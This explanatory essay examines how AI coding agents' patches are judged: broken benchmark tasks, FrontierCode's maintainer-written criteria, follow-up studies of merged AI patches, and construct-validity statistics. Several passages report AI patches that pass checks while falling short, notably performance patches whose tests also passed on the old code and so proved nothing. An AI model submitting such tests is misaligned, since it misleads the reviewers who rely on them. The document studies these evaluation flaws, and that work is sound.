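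The auditors did not fully agree either. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that a task's main problem was tests that checked too little. Auditing the criterion helps, but it requires another set of judges, who also make mistakes.

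### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Maintainers are inconsistent partly because they judge each patch afresh. In *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers set their standards in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote detailed criteria for a good patch. A patch that fails any of the essential criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

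The design guards against both accepting bad patches and rejecting good ones. Each task's writer tries to produce a bad patch that scores well, then a good patch that differs from the reference solution and scores badly. If an agent chooses a different name for a function, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which would solve the problem with `get_annotation`. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they say in one place that the figure covers only wrongly accepted patches and in another that it covers all misjudgements.

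In one of their examples, this kind of judging caught a problem that no test of the output could. A project wanted every warning to go through a new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made sending all warnings through the function an essential criterion, so the patch failed.

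Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, applies this kind of test to newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. On the previous version they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The new version has larger tasks as well as more essential criteria, so the drop does not measure the effect of stricter judging alone. These scores also do not update METR's result, because they are weighted totals from the company's own benchmark, and nobody asked a maintainer whether to merge each patch.

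Lu and colleagues intended the criteria to capture what maintainers would merge, but by version 2.0 the criteria went further. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found cases that the merged patches had missed. One merged patch had a security flaw, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. They had never wanted a security flaw, so someone who believes in a true objective can argue that the written criteria were getting closer to what the maintainers wanted. That is plausible for security but less clear for style, where writing a criterion may settle a question the maintainers had left open.

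### What a merge decision misses

Acceptance by a maintainer is also a proxy, because merged code can contain security flaws. Two studies from September 2026 looked at what happened to AI-written patches after projects accepted them.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 improved performance on the main workload, and nine made no significant difference or made it worse. Of the patches, 28 came with tests, but 17 of those had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of a gain. A reviewer can read such a patch carefully and approve of every line without knowing whether it makes the code faster.

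*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions from AI agents to see whether they later needed fixing. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions to the same projects. If 10% of human contributions needed fixing, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. When they were merged, the contributions that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. A later fix does not prove that merging was a mistake, and agents may have received different kinds of work. But if the signs of trouble are hardly visible at the time of merging, a more careful reviewer would probably not have caught many of these cases.

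### Combining several imperfect measures

Tests, reviewers and later experience each miss something, so it seems sensible to combine them. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because no single question measures a trait such as openness to experience. They developed the idea of construct validity to judge what a score is evidence for.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The coding benchmarks are unusually well examined by these standards, and much of what we know about their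 faults comes from that examination.

A little algebra shows what combining measures can achieve. Suppose n measures each give a patch a score

sᵢ = q + b + eᵢ,

where q is the patch's real quality, b is an error that all the measures share, and eᵢ is an error peculiar to measure i. The average score is q + b plus the average of the separate errors. If those errors are independent and typically about 10 points in size, their average is typically about 5 points with four measures and 2 points with 25. The shared error b stays the same however many measures there are. Two sets of tests that a programmer writes from one bug report, as in the example of 100 patches, have a shared error of this kind.

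The scores do not determine b either. A patch with a quality of 70 and no shared error gets the same average as a patch with a quality of 60 and a shared error of 10. Separating quality from shared error requires other information, as does separating goals from mistakes in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how this works when researchers can measure the shared influence. The starting point is a standard model from psychology,

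x = Lf + e,

in which x is a list of benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L says how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error. Scores that are supposed to reflect the same ability should rise and fall together, which is called *convergent validity*. They should also be more closely related to each other than to scores for other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. If a model's results on one mathematics benchmark predicted its results in history as well as they predicted its results on another mathematics benchmark, there would be little reason to say that either measured mathematical ability in particular.

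Language models that score well on one benchmark often score well on others. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of 591 models in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors largely reflect model size, because larger models tend to score higher on most benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks doesn't separate ability from size, since size affects those scores too. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, abilities influence scores, and each score can contain measurement error. It described the results more economically than the standard psychological model and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error.

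This remedy depends on having a measure of size, and nobody has a similar measure for a requirement that every test and reviewer has overlooked. Statistics can combine the evidence people have collected, but someone still has to collect the kind of evidence that could reveal the omission.

It therefore helps to choose measures whose errors have different causes. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests. This was a reasonable substitute for the checks the maintainers lacked, but it may have led some of them to trust the tests on a point they would otherwise have examined. For the calendar library, the three approaches would expose different faults.

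| Fault | Maintainers review patches that passed | Engineers audit the tests | Researchers follow merged patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch returns a date for 45 January | Found if a reviewer thinks of it | Found if an auditor thinks of it | Found if a user enters it and complains |
| A test demands particular wording in a warning | Missed | Found | Missed |
| The code is hard to read | Found | Missed | Found late, if repairs become slow |
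| The patch makes date conversions slower | Missed unless someone measures it | Missed unless someone asks about speed | Found if someone measures it |

In the second row, a good patch with different wording fails the test, so the maintainers never see it. Only someone who examines the rejected work or the test itself can discover the mistake.

### Noise and real disagreement

Averaging several reviewers makes sense if each patch has a right verdict and reviewers sometimes get it wrong. METR assumes the same in its adjustment, which treats maintainers' rejections of 32% of the human patches as noise. Some of those rejections may instead have occurred because today's maintainers have different standards from the people who merged the patches.

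Experts often disagree even after training or discussion. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers assess 46 of their papers, and agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's proof for problem 1051 accepted the same axioms but disagreed about how much detail the proof needed.

Researchers could separate noise from disagreement by showing each patch to two maintainers, then showing it to both again some months later. If Ana accepts a patch in March and rejects it in September, although nothing relevant has changed, her verdicts are noisy and an average of several would be more reliable. If Ana accepts it both times and Ben rejects it both times, they probably have different standards. METR had only one maintainer review each patch, so its data cannot show how much of the 32% is noise and how much is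 disagreement.

A better judge can reduce noise but cannot settle a difference in standards. Asking 100 more maintainers to choose between 28 and 31 March would show how many prefer each date, but the project would still have to choose one before a test could be right or wrong.
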